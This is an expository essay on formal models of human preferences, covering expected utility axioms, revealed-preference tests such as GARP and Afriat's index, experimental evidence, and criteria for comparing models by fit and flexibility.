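# Modelling human preferences: complex utility functions and simpler models

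## What is a model of human preferences, and what makes one better than another?

A model of human preferences is a formal description of how a person ranks possible choices or outcomes. Economists use such models to forecast how shoppers respond to prices, philosophers use them to work out what makes a set of wants coherent, and computer scientists use them to give machines goals that people would accept. Some models assign one number to each outcome, while others describe how a person's attention moves between the possible consequences of a choice. Indefinitely many models can fit the same person, and the right one to use depends partly on its purpose.

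### From rankings to numbers

Most of these models start from a preference relation, which ranks options in pairs. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok if they find Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok but do not find Bangkok at least as good as Cardiff. If they find each at least as good as the other, they find the two equally good.

A utility function turns the ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for preferred options. The utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters. For example, the scores 1, 2, 3 and the scores 1, 50, 51 record the same ranking of three holidays. Ordinal utilities are enough for choices between outcomes that are certain, but not for choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this by comparing an even chance of two outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 to an even chance of two others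 with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

Modelling choices between gambles therefore requires cardinal utility, in which the distances between the numbers are meaningful as well as their order. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring those distances with lotteries. Suppose a traveller likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she finds the two equally good. If that happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

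The calculation behind that figure is the expected utility of the lottery: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. Here that gives 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. In general, for a lottery L with outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

EU(L) = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + …

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If we move Amsterdam from 0 to 1 and Cardiff from 1 to 5, Bangkok moves from 3/4 to 4, but the traveller's preferences are the same. For the same reason, we can't use the numbers to compare how strongly different people feel. Two travellers may both put Bangkok at 3/4 although one longs for Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad option.

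### The four axioms

The measurement above relies on the assumption that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions on her preference relation.

Her preferences must be complete, meaning that she ranks every pair of options. This is easy to accept for three holidays but harder for options that differ in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty.

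Her preferences must also be transitive, which means that if Bangkok is at least as good as Amsterdam, and Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam. The standard argument for this requirement is the money pump. A traveller who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff will swap an Amsterdam ticket for a Bangkok one, swap that for a Cardiff one, and then pay a little to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. She ends up with her original ticket and less money, and a trader could repeat the swaps.

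Continuity requires that some odds exist at which a lottery between the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the middle one. Without it, odds like the traveller's 3/4 might not exist. People who object that no chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10 would probably still cross a road to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

Independence requires her to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common. If she likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, she must also like a coin flip between Bangkok and Cardiff at least as much as a coin flip between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

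Many people break this last condition, as the French economist Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953. In one version of his example, a hundred numbered tickets go into a draw. People choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain sum. They then choose between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with nothing on the remaining tickets in either case. Many now go for the $2,500. Expected utility cannot accommodate both choices. After cancelling what the options share, the preference for the certain sum requires

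0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0),

and the preference for the $2,500 gamble requires the same inequality with the sign reversed. No assignment of numbers satisfies both. Decision theorists still disagree about what to conclude, since people who choose this way do not seem irrational, and they can explain themselves: the small risk of ending with nothing matters more to them when they could have had $2,400 for sure.

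### What the theorem establishes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value reproduces the ranking. This kind of result is called a representation theorem. If the traveller's preferences satisfy the axioms, the function exists, even if she chooses every holiday by ringing her sister and taking her suggestion. The theorem does not imply that her brain stores the numbers or multiplies them by probabilities. Another reference article, also titled *Decision Theory*, makes the same point about the version of the theory that uses the person's own probabilities. It explains that rational people merely act as if they maximised expected utility, and that the theory does not offer maximisation as a procedure for deciding.

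That leaves open what the preferences themselves are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two ways to read the formalism. Either utilities and probabilities are basic and determine what a person should prefer, or preferences are basic and a theorist derives the utilities from them as a summary. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) discusses a related dispute. Behaviourists hold that preferences and beliefs only redescribe how people are disposed to behave, while mentalists hold that they are real states of mind, as real as electrons, which also cannot be seen. Behaviourism has long been out of fashion in psychology, but it remains influential in economics through the theory of revealed preference, which defines preferences by choices or infers them from choices alone.

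The dispute over whether preferences are choices or judgements changes what the axioms mean. A revealed-preference theorist can take it for granted that preferences are complete, because a person who has to choose will choose something. But if preferences are judgements, a person forced to pick between two options may have no view about which is better, and in that case the model attributes to her a preference she doesn't have.

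### Three purposes

People build models of preferences for at least three purposes: to predict what people will do, to find out what is good for people or what they value, and to specify what a machine should pursue on people's behalf.

Suppose a woman buys a packet of cigarettes every morning and tells her friends that she wishes she did not. A utility function that assigns a high number to cigarettes will predict tomorrow's purchase very well. But it looks doubtful as an account of what is good for her, and it does not obviously capture what she values. A household robot given this function as its goal would keep her supplied with cigarettes. The test of success depends on how the function is used. Tomorrow's purchase can show that a forecast was wrong, but her purchases alone cannot settle whether she would be better off without the habit. If a robot acts on the function, errors in it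 also affect her directly.

### Sotala's objection and a reply from economics

In *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a 2010 post on the online forum LessWrong, Kaj Sotala objected to the habit of talking as though each individual had a utility function. He granted that an "insanely complex utility function" could in principle capture a person's preferences, but argued that infinitely many other models could too, so the possibility alone is no reason to use a utility function. He proposed judging models by how useful they are and by how few of their assumptions mislead the user's intuitions.

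By that standard, Sotala thought, utility functions suit the design of artificial agents. Designers want an agent to be predictable, to have stable preferences, and to be immune to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Humans lack these features. Sotala quoted three complaints that the philosopher Tim van Gelder made in 1995 about classical utility theory and its descendants. According to van Gelder, these theories do not explain the motives that make an outcome valuable to someone. They treat utilities as static, so they cannot explain why preferences change or conflict. They also leave out deliberation, including the known links between how long people think and what they choose. Sotala described decision field theory, a model of how attention shifts during a decision, as a more realistic alternative. He had come across it only two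 days earlier, and he noted that it too kept the value of each outcome fixed over time.

A utility function could mislead here. Someone who pictures a friend as having one will expect a definite answer to how much the friend values her job compared with living near her parents. If the friend's answer changes from week to week, they will tend to think that she has made a mistake or learned something new, and overlook the possibility that she had no settled answer.

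Some of van Gelder's complaints matter more than others to Sotala's conclusion. A commenter asked Sotala whether he meant models of behaviour or models of values, and he replied that he was mainly thinking about values, though he also found the models of behaviour suspect. A model that omits deliberation could still be right about what a person values. The complaint about static utilities is more damaging, because a model with fixed values will be wrong about anyone whose values change.

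In the comments on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, one person asked why, if people lack utility functions, nobody on the forum had got rich by selling them Dutch books. They answered that most people turn down clever-looking bets. This weakens the money pump as a guide to real people, since someone can have intransitive preferences for years without meeting a trader who would exploit them.

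Another commenter defended the simple model, arguing that a model is not much use unless it predicts better than its rivals, and that microeconomics predicts human behaviour quite well from a very simple picture of rationality. The commenter's examples were that people buy less when a price rises and that housing runs short when a government caps rents. A person's true utility function may be intractable, but economists can assume a much simpler one and suppose that people maximise it reasonably well within their limits. Decision field theory seemed to have passed only artificial laboratory tests, and the commenter doubted that it predicted behaviour outside the laboratory well enough to justify its complexity.

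A critic in the thread called the prediction about prices trivial and disputed others, such as the claim that minimum wages cause unemployment. The critic is partly right about triviality. Suppose a shopper splits $100 at random between bread and everything else, with every split equally likely. On average she spends $50 on bread, which buys 50 loaves at $1 each or 25 at $2. Her average demand falls as the price rises, even though she isn't maximising anything. The prediction's success is therefore a good reason to use the simple model for forecasting demand, but it is weak evidence that shoppers have utility functions.

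Sotala conceded that it can be useful to think of people as having utility functions and said that he should have put this in the post. He added that the user must keep in mind that this is a simplified model, appropriate in some situations but not all.

### Three meanings of simplicity

Sotala and his critic both asked for a simple model, but the critic meant one with little machinery, while Sotala meant one with few misleading assumptions. People use "simplicity" to refer to at least three properties, and a model can have one of them without the others.

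A model with few parameters, meaning few numbers that the modeller can adjust to fit a person, is not necessarily bold. For example, a modeller could record every choice a person ever makes between a left-hand and a right-hand option as a string of digits, 1 for left and 2 for right, and put a decimal point in front. That number would be the only parameter of a model that fits anybody.

That model lacks simplicity in the sense of ruling out behaviour. Expected utility has this kind of simplicity despite its many free numbers. With a thousand possible outcomes, it has 998 of them once the modeller has fixed the zero and the unit, but no setting yields the Allais choices. How much it rules out depends on how the modeller describes the outcomes. If "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" counts as a different outcome from plain "nothing", the Allais choices fit. With enough redescription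 of this kind, a utility function can fit any agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a trade-off between fit and simplicity as one possible restraint, so that a modeller may not invent a new outcome for every awkward choice.

The remaining sense of simplicity, and the one closest to Sotala's worry, is that a model relies on few unstated assumptions about people. Consider the rule that people always choose the gamble with the highest average payout in money. It is as simple as a model can be in the other two senses, because it has no free parameters and rules out a great deal. But it implies that an extra $100 matters as much to a millionaire as to a poor person, and that nobody cares about risk for its own sake. A bare list of a person's past choices is as long as the person's history and rules out nothing about the future, but it assumes hardly anything about what people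 are like.

Economists have formal measures of how much behaviour a model rules out. A model's unstated claims are harder to count, but one way to find them is to look for a person the model cannot describe. Expected utility, for example, cannot describe someone who will not rank two more people learning to read above or below two more people living to sixty, but who does not consider the two outcomes equally good either.

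## Can any behaviour be described by a utility function?

Some utility function fits any behaviour, as long as the modeller may attach utilities to anything at all. Tim Tyler, a commenter on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, gave a recipe that works for any agent whose behaviour a computer could simulate. Start with a model M that takes in everything the agent has seen and remembers, and outputs the agent's next action. Then give that action a utility of 1 and every other action a utility of 0. If h stands for what the agent has seen and remembers, and a for an action,

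u(a, h) = 1 if a = M(h), and 0 otherwise.

An agent that maximises u always does what M outputs. The same construction works for a chess program, a moth and a shopper who keeps changing her mind.

Tyler offered this recipe in reply to Sotala's remark that a person's utility function would be insanely complex. The recipe adds only a few lines to M, so Tyler concluded that the utility function need be only slightly more complex than the simplest possible model. He was right that the recipe adds little, but the function still contains M, so it will be enormous if the simplest accurate model of a person is enormous.

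### Objections to Tyler's recipe

One critic in the thread said that Tyler's function was not a model at all. It cannot help us predict the agent's action, the critic argued, because we have to know the action before we can assign the utilities. This goes slightly too far, because if M predicts well, then M with utilities attached predicts equally well. But M makes the prediction, and the 1s and 0s only record it. Sotala's objection was milder. He said that the recipe converts a model's output into another format, and that he would still be mainly interested in the underlying model.

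Another commenter objected that utilities belong to outcomes, not actions, since an action rarely settles what happens. Tyler answered that an agent controls only its actions and that the rest of the world determines the outcome. His answer keeps the recipe consistent but loses much of what makes utility functions useful, which is predicting behaviour when circumstances change. We can work out that a commuter will take a taxi when the bus drivers strike if we know that she values getting to work on time, but not if we know only that "takes the bus" had a utility of 1 yesterday.

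The recipe also applies to things that nobody regards as agents. A critic pointed out that atoms would become perfect maximisers whose goal is to follow Brownian motion, the random jostling of small particles. Tyler replied that physicists do describe nature this way, for example with the principle of least action, which derives an object's path from a quantity that the path minimises. The response was that calling every such quantity "utility" adds no content. Tyler agreed that it was not supposed to add any, since he used the word as a name for whatever an agent optimises.

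Tyler argued that utility functions give theorists a common format for proving general theorems and for comparing agents with very different designs, such as a human and a machine. The format does help with theorems, but it helps less with comparing what two agents want. Suppose a thermostat turns on the heating in an empty house whenever the temperature drops below 5°C, and a caretaker next door does the same by hand to stop the pipes from freezing. If M covers only ordinary winter nights, Tyler's recipe gives both of them the same utility function. But if someone drained the pipes, the caretaker would stop and the thermostat would not. To predict this, we need a model of what the caretaker is trying to achieve.

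### How one purchase can contradict another

A utility function rules out some behaviour only when the modeller limits what utility may depend on. In the theory of consumer choice, utility depends only on the bundle a person buys, meaning the quantity of each good, and not on the day of the week, the prices or what else was on the shelf. The same bundle must then have the same utility every time, so one purchase can conflict with another.

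A buyer who finds all bundles equally good maximises her utility whatever she buys, so a function that gives every bundle the same number fits any set of purchases. Economists therefore also assume that utility increases with the amount of each good.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed what economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, a test of whether a person's purchases are consistent. If she buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded a second, she fails the test if she also buys the second when she could have afforded the first.

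Suppose a buyer faces prices of 2 for bread and 1 for milk, and takes 4 loaves and 2 pints. We can write the prices as (2,1) and the bundle as (4,2). Later the prices change to (1,2), and she takes (2,4). She spends 10 each time:

2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10 and 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10.

But each bundle would have cost her only 8 when she bought the other one:

2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8 and 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 8.

No increasing utility function fits these purchases. At the first prices, she could have bought (2,4) and spent the remaining 2 on two more pints, giving her (2,6). She bought (4,2) instead, so (4,2) must have at least as much utility as (2,6), which must have more than (2,4) because it contains more milk. So (4,2) has more utility than (2,4). At the second prices, she could have bought (6,2), and the same reasoning implies that (2,4) has more utility than (4,2), which contradicts the first result.

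### The generalised axiom and Afriat's theorem

Encyclopedia.pub's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* notes that a person's purchases can satisfy the weak axiom, which rules out direct reversals, without fitting a single transitive ranking. For example, suppose a shopper buys three bundles of bread, milk and cheese over three weeks: A is (2,1,0), B is (0,2,1) and C is (1,0,2).

| Prices | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
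|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: (2,1,2) | 5 (she buys this) | 4 | 6 |
| Week 2: (2,2,1) | 6 | 5 (she buys this) | 4 |
| Week 3: (1,2,2) | 4 | 6 | 5 (she buys this) |

She has 5 to spend each week. In week 1 she buys A when B is cheaper, in week 2 she buys B when C is cheaper, and in week 3 she buys C when A is cheaper. No two of these choices contradict each other directly, because she cannot afford A in week 2, B in week 3, or C in week 1. But together they form a cycle like the one in the money pump.

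The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out cycles of any length. Write p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p. If a person buys x at prices p, her purchase directly reveals that she likes x at least as much as y when

p·x ≥ p·y.

Purchases can also reveal this indirectly, through a chain that runs from x to y by way of other bundles. GARP requires that whenever a chain leads from x to y, and the person bought y at prices q, then

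q·y ≤ q·x.

In words, if her purchases reveal that she likes x at least as much as y, then x must have cost at least as much as y when she bought y. Otherwise, she could have bought x and had money left over.

The economist Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is sufficient. As *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) states the theorem, a continuous and increasing utility function fits a set of purchases if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP. A function fits if it gives each bundle the person bought at least as much utility as every other bundle that cost the same or less. We can therefore use a list of prices and quantities to test whether the person could have been maximising utility, without first guessing the form of the function.

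Afriat's theorem also implies that if any increasing function fits the purchases, so does one that is both increasing and concave, which roughly means that extra units of a good add less and less utility. Purchases of this kind therefore can't count against the assumption of concavity, even if it is false. More generally, many different functions fit the same finite list of purchases, so passing the test shows that a suitable utility function exists but not which one the person has.

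### Measuring how inconsistent someone is

GARP gives only a yes or a no, and nearly everyone who makes enough choices breaks it somewhere. Afriat therefore suggested measuring the size of the violations with what economists now call the critical cost efficiency index. The idea is to shrink every budget by the same proportion until the conflict disappears. For a number e between 0 and 1, count a purchase of x as revealing a preference over y only if

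e × (p·x) ≥ p·y.

The index is the highest e at which the remaining revealed preferences contain no violation, or the limit from below if there is no highest value. A person who satisfies GARP scores 1.

For the buyer of bread and milk, the condition is e × 10 ≥ 8. If e is above 0.8, each bundle still costs less than the reduced budget for the other, and the conflict remains. When e is 0.8, the reduced budget is exactly 8. Neither purchase then reveals a strict preference, and the buyer could find the two bundles equally good, so her index is 0.8.

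The two halves of that conflict happen to be equally large. Suppose instead that her second purchase had been (3, 3.5), which also costs 10 at prices (1,2) but would have cost 9.5 at the first prices. Shrinking the budgets by just over 5% would then remove the conflict, because her first purchase would no longer reveal a preference for (4,2) over (3, 3.5). Her index would be 0.95, even though the other half of the conflict is as large as before.

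*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) interprets the index as a measure of wasted money. If our original buyer finds (4,2) and (2,4) equally good, she spent 10 each time when she could have had the same utility for 8, so she wasted 20% of her budget.

### What people do in budget experiments

Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, tested how closely people satisfy GARP when they choose between risky options. They recruited 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley. In each of 50 rounds, a participant saw a line on a computer screen and clicked a point on it to divide tokens between two accounts. The computer then picked one account at random, and only the tokens in that account counted. At the end, each participant received the earnings from one randomly selected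 round, at 50 cents a token.

The lines varied at random, so sometimes the first account could hold more tokens and sometimes the second could. For example, a line might allow 90 tokens in the first account alone, 45 in the second alone, or 30 in each. If the accounts are equally likely to be paid out, the participant can choose $15 for certain, a coin flip between $45 and nothing, or anything in between.

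The average index was 0.954, and 60 of the 93 participants scored above 0.95. For comparison, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who picked points on the lines at random. Their average was 0.60, and none scored above 0.95, though random choosers would score higher in an experiment with fewer rounds. The Berkeley participants therefore chose in a way that some utility function describes closely.

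However, this was often not an expected utility function. One participant put all his tokens in the cheaper account when the prices were far apart, as someone would who cared only about the average payout. When the prices were close together he split his tokens almost equally, as someone would who could not bear any risk. Expected utility can accommodate either habit but not both. Choi and colleagues therefore fitted a more general function to the choices. For two equally likely accounts that pay x and y, it is

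U(x, y) = the smaller of α × u(x) + u(y) and u(x) + α × u(y).

If α is 1, this is expected utility. If α is greater than 1, the account that pays less gets extra weight, which represents an aversion to disappointment. The analysis excluded nine people whose index was below 0.8 and a few others with unusual habits. Of the 80 who remained, 56 had an estimated α above 1. A high score on Afriat's index is thus good evidence for a stable ranking of the options, but not for the independence axiom.

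In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) later gave 25 similar choices to a much broader group of 1,182 adults, drawn from a panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. The average index was 0.881, noticeably lower than in Berkeley, even though a test with 25 choices is easier than one with 50. People with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than those with high incomes, and older people scored 5.1 points lower than younger ones.

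Among households with similar incomes, education and family circumstances, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher on the index also had 15 to 19% more wealth. Choi and colleagues took this as evidence that the index measures a general ability to make good decisions. Controlling for income from earlier years hardly changed the result, so past income is less likely to explain it. But the data are correlational, and people who take care over an online task may also take care over their savings.

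There are other reasons not to equate the index with rationality. Someone who becomes bolder halfway through the session can violate GARP, even if she maximises one utility function before the change and another after it. A person who always splits the tokens equally scores a perfect 1, whether she hates risk or just wants to finish quickly. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may satisfy GARP by following a simple rule to cope with a complex problem, and that the preferences they reveal may then differ from their true ones.

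Choices that look foolish can also get perfect scores. In the Dutch experiment, both accounts were equally likely to pay out, so a person who put everything in the first account every time could have had more tokens at the same odds by switching whenever the second account was cheaper. Yet she satisfies GARP, because she maximises the function U(x, y) = x.

Choi and colleagues checked for this by adding a mirror image of each participant's choices, with the accounts swapped, and recalculating the index. This assumes that people should not care which account pays them, so 40 tokens from the first account count as the same outcome as 40 tokens from the second. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733, so the same behaviour looked far less consistent under this assumption.

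### Sen's last apple

The economist Amartya Sen gave a well-known example of how much depends on the way outcomes are described. A dinner guest is offered a basket with one apple left. She would like the apple, but taking the last one would be rude, so she takes nothing. If the basket had contained two apples, she would have taken one.

If we describe her options as "an apple" and "nothing", she violates the weak axiom, because she takes nothing when she could have an apple and takes an apple when she could have nothing. But there is nothing wrong with her preferences, since she just dislikes taking the last apple and doesn't mind taking one when another remains. If we describe these as different outcomes, she no longer violates the axiom.

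But redescription can remove any conflict, as it did for the Allais choices. In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz imagines someone who picks an apple over a banana. She may prefer apples, want to leave the banana for him, or like to take whatever is on the left. She might even care about taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris. If we allow for everything she might care about, no option ever occurs twice, so none of her choices can contradict another, and we are back to Tyler's recipe.

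Economists usually avoid this by assuming that people care only about bundles of goods. Schwarz objects that people also care about other things, so the resulting functions often misrepresent what they value. For example, the function for Sen's guest would leave out the guest's concern for manners.

The philosopher John Broome proposed a rule between these extremes, which is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. "The last apple" counts as a separate outcome because it is reasonable to care about leaving an apple for someone else. "An apple on a Monday" does not, since it is hard to see why anyone should care about the day.

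Broome's rule gives the axioms some content again, but to apply it we need to know what it is reasonable to care about, and we cannot learn that from a record of someone's choices alone. We have to make a normative assumption about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and we cannot test this assumption by observing behaviour. The mirror-image calculation in the Dutch experiment also relied on a normative assumption, that nobody has a good reason to prefer tokens from the first account. That one seems safe. We can be less sure what to assume about someone who refuses a well-paid job because her father would have disapproved of it.

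### Hausman's objection

Choices may reveal little about preferences even when we describe the outcomes correctly. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that we can't infer preferences from choices without knowing what the person believes. Suppose a man prefers apples to bananas but takes the banana because he wrongly thinks the apple is made of wax. An observer who knew only what he took would wrongly conclude that he prefers bananas.

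The same gap affects a smoker who buys a packet every morning. She may think cigarettes are harmless, or she may think they will shorten her life and buy them anyway. Her purchases are the same in both cases, but they imply very different things about how much she values her health.

Hausman also points out that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. Suppose Ann picks the restaurant and Ben then orders a dish for them to share. Ann's decision depends on which dishes she likes and what she expects Ben to order. But she never chooses between the dishes, so if preferences were nothing more than choices, she would have no preferences among them, and game theory, which studies situations like this, could not assign utilities to the outcomes.

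Hausman also complains that revealed preference makes explanations trivial. If "David preferred the apple" just means that David chose it when he could have had something else, it does not explain why he chose it. He thinks economists avoid this problem in practice, because they explain choices by what people believe and how they rank the consequences. He objects mainly to what economists say about preferences. Dietrich and List also defend mentalism, arguing that it fits the best scientific practice.

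### Thoma's defence of revealed preference

The philosopher Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts part of the argument from beliefs. Thoma agrees that the theorist must consider a person's state of mind to describe the options, but she argues that this is all the objection establishes. In her view, preferences can still be patterns of choice, and economists can keep their usual methods.

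This is a good reply to the wax apple example. If we describe the man's options as he sees them, he chose a banana over a wax apple. He does prefer a banana to a wax apple, and we can establish this from his choice without treating the preference as a further mental state.

The reply is harder to apply when the person is unsure. Schwarz considers someone who merely suspects that the apple is wax. Whether he takes it depends on how strong his suspicion is and how much he would mind being wrong. One solution is to treat taking the apple as a gamble that yields either a real apple or a wax one. The theorist then has to know which gamble the man thinks he is taking, and Schwarz doubts that there is always a suitable description of the act. So the beliefs that Thoma allows may have to include a good deal about how people understand their situation.

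Thoma's concession makes almost no difference in the budget experiments. Participants know the odds and can see how many tokens each point on the line would give them, so the experimenters can describe the options as the participants see them with little guesswork. The concession matters more in the case of the smoker, because the observer has to find out what she believes about the risks before inferring from her purchases how she values her health.

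Kate Vredenburgh addresses the complaint about trivial explanations, which Thoma's argument does not, in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020). She argues that defenders of revealed preference should reject the view of explanation on which the complaint rests, and hold instead that a theory explains by unifying, that is, by showing that many separate facts fit a small number of patterns. On this view, a utility function with two parameters can help explain 50 choices in the Berkeley experiment, even if it doesn't describe anything in the participant's mind. Tyler's utilities explain nothing by this standard, because they only relabel whatever pattern M has already found.

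## How can a model's usefulness and parsimony be measured?

A two-parameter utility function that summarises 50 choices is impressive only if it could not have summarised almost any 50 choices. Statisticians and economists have several ways to check this, most of which reward a model for fitting what people do and penalise it for being able to fit other behaviour too. These methods differ in how they measure that flexibility.

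### Counting parameters

The simplest approach is to count the model's parameters, as the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) do. Both start from the likelihood L, which is the probability that the model gives to the observed data when its parameters take their best-fitting values. For a model with k parameters and n observations,

AIC = −2 log L + 2k and BIC = −2 log L + k log n,

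where log is the natural logarithm and a lower score is better.

For example, suppose a woman chooses ten times between a sure sum and a gamble, and takes the sure sum eight times. One model fixes her chance of taking the sure sum at 80%. Another estimates the chance from her choices, and the best-fitting value is also 80%. Both models have a likelihood of 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.0067, but the fixed model gets an AIC of 10.0 and the adjustable one gets 12.0 because of the penalty for its extra parameter. If she had taken the sure sum only five times, the scores would have been 18.3 and 15.9, so the adjustable model would have been better despite the penalty.

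However, one parameter can encode far more information than another. The earlier model, which represents a person's choices as the digits of a single number, fits the ten choices perfectly, so its likelihood is 1. Its AIC is only 2.0, which is lower, and therefore better, than that of either sensible model.

The same problem affects models that economists use. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, compared two-parameter versions of two models of risky choice, expected utility and the dual theory. In the dual theory, people value money in proportion to its amount but give distorted weights to probabilities. Cueva used each model to simulate 10,000 sets of noisy certainty equivalents for 50 lotteries. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person values the same as a given lottery. AIC and BIC picked the dual theory more than 99% of the time when it had generated the data,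 but they picked expected utility only 48% of the time when it had, which is no better than chance.

Both parameters in the expected utility model affect how quickly the value of extra money diminishes, so their effects partly overlap. The parameters of the dual theory change separate features of the probability weights. The dual theory can therefore often fit noisy data generated by the expected utility model better than that model can itself, and a criterion that only counts parameters doesn't correct for this.

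Cueva recommends a different penalty, based on the principle of minimum description length. This principle treats a model as a code for compressing data and prefers the model that gives the shortest description. The length is

−log L + C,

where C measures the model's flexibility. To calculate C, take every data set that could have occurred, find the highest likelihood the model can reach on each, add these up, and take the logarithm of the total.

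In the example there are 1,024 possible sequences of ten choices. The fixed model's probabilities for them add up to 1, so C is log 1 = 0. The digit model can give every sequence a likelihood of 1, so its total is 1,024 and C is log 1,024 = 6.9. The adjustable model's total is 4.66, so C is log 4.66 = 1.5.

| Model of the ten choices | Parameters | AIC | BIC | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
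| Fixed 80% chance | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Adjustable chance | 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 | 6.5 |
| Choices as digits | 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

Description length ranks the digit model last. In Cueva's simulations, it also identified the right model 99% of the time, whichever model had generated the data. This is strong evidence that the penalty works when one of the candidates is true, but weaker evidence about real people, whose choices probably don't come from any of the models being compared.

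### Predicting new choices

The digit model also cannot predict an eleventh choice, because the number that records the first ten choices does not determine the next digit.

Researchers use this idea to detect overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance patterns in the data and then predicts new data badly. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes the usual method, cross-validation. The researcher splits the data into, say, ten parts, fits the model to nine, and measures its errors on the tenth. She repeats this until each part has served as the test once, then averages the errors. The method works for any model that makes predictions, even if nobody can count its parameters.

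Cross-validation scores models on predictive accuracy, so it penalises flexibility only when flexibility makes the predictions worse. With enough data, even a very flexible model stops overfitting, so cross-validation tends to favour more and more flexible models as data sets grow (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020, *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*). It can also select the wrong model when data sets are small. In Cueva's simulations, it recovered expected utility only 68% of the time, because the model's two parameters were poorly estimated and its predictions were unstable.

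The test data also normally come from the same source as the rest of the data, so a model that scores well may still predict poorly in new circumstances, such as a bus strike for the commuter.

### Averaging over parameter values

The marginal likelihood penalises flexibility without an explicit penalty term. A statistician decides in advance how plausible each parameter value is, which is called setting a prior. The likelihood is then averaged over all the values, weighted by the prior, rather than calculated only at the best-fitting ones.

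If every chance from 0 to 100% is equally plausible in the adjustable model, its average likelihood for the eight safe choices is 0.0020, compared with 0.0067 for the fixed model. Both models include 80%, but the adjustable model also includes values such as 10%, which fit very poorly and lower its average. If the woman had taken the sure sum five times, the adjustable model would have had the higher likelihood, 0.00036 compared with 0.00010.

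The result depends on the prior. If the statistician had considered only chances between 70% and 90%, the adjustable model's average would have been 0.0060, nearly as high as the fixed model's. The narrower range is reasonable if earlier studies support it, but two people who choose different ranges can reach different verdicts from the same formula and data. Einsiedler (2026) adds in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that the marginal likelihood merges fit and flexibility into one number, so a reader can't tell whether a model scored badly because it was wrong or because it was vague.

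### Selten's measure

In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a measure for theories that divide behaviour into what is allowed and what is not. Let r be the share of observations that the theory allows, and a the share of all possible observations that it allows. The score is

m = r − a.

A theory that allows everything is always right, but it scores 1 − 1 = 0.

The measure is useful for tests of the generalised axiom, or GARP, because people can pass these tests very easily. The buyer in the earlier example spends 10 when bread costs 2 and milk costs 1, and later spends 10 when bread costs 1 and milk costs 2. Her purchases conflict only if each bundle would have been affordable when she bought the other. If she picks a point on each budget line at random, each bundle has a 1/3 chance of being affordable at the other prices, so she breaks the axiom with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.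 The theory of utility maximisation therefore allows 8/9 of her possible pairs of purchases. Even if every buyer in a survey passed, the theory would score only 1 − 8/9 ≈ 0.11.

The theory's score drops to 0 if the buyer has 25 to spend the second time. She can then afford anything she could have bought before, and any bundle that uses up the 25 would have been too expensive the first time, so no pair of purchases can conflict. This matters for surveys of real spending, in which incomes change and the researcher does not choose the prices.

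Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, used Selten's measure to address this problem. They noted that when households pass, it is hard to know whether to credit the theory or to conclude that "almost anything goes". Their data, described in a 2010 working paper, came from a large, nationally representative panel survey of Spanish consumers. They concluded that accounting for the size of the allowed region can radically change our view of how well the theory performs. The comparison with random choosers in the Berkeley experiment served a similar purpose.

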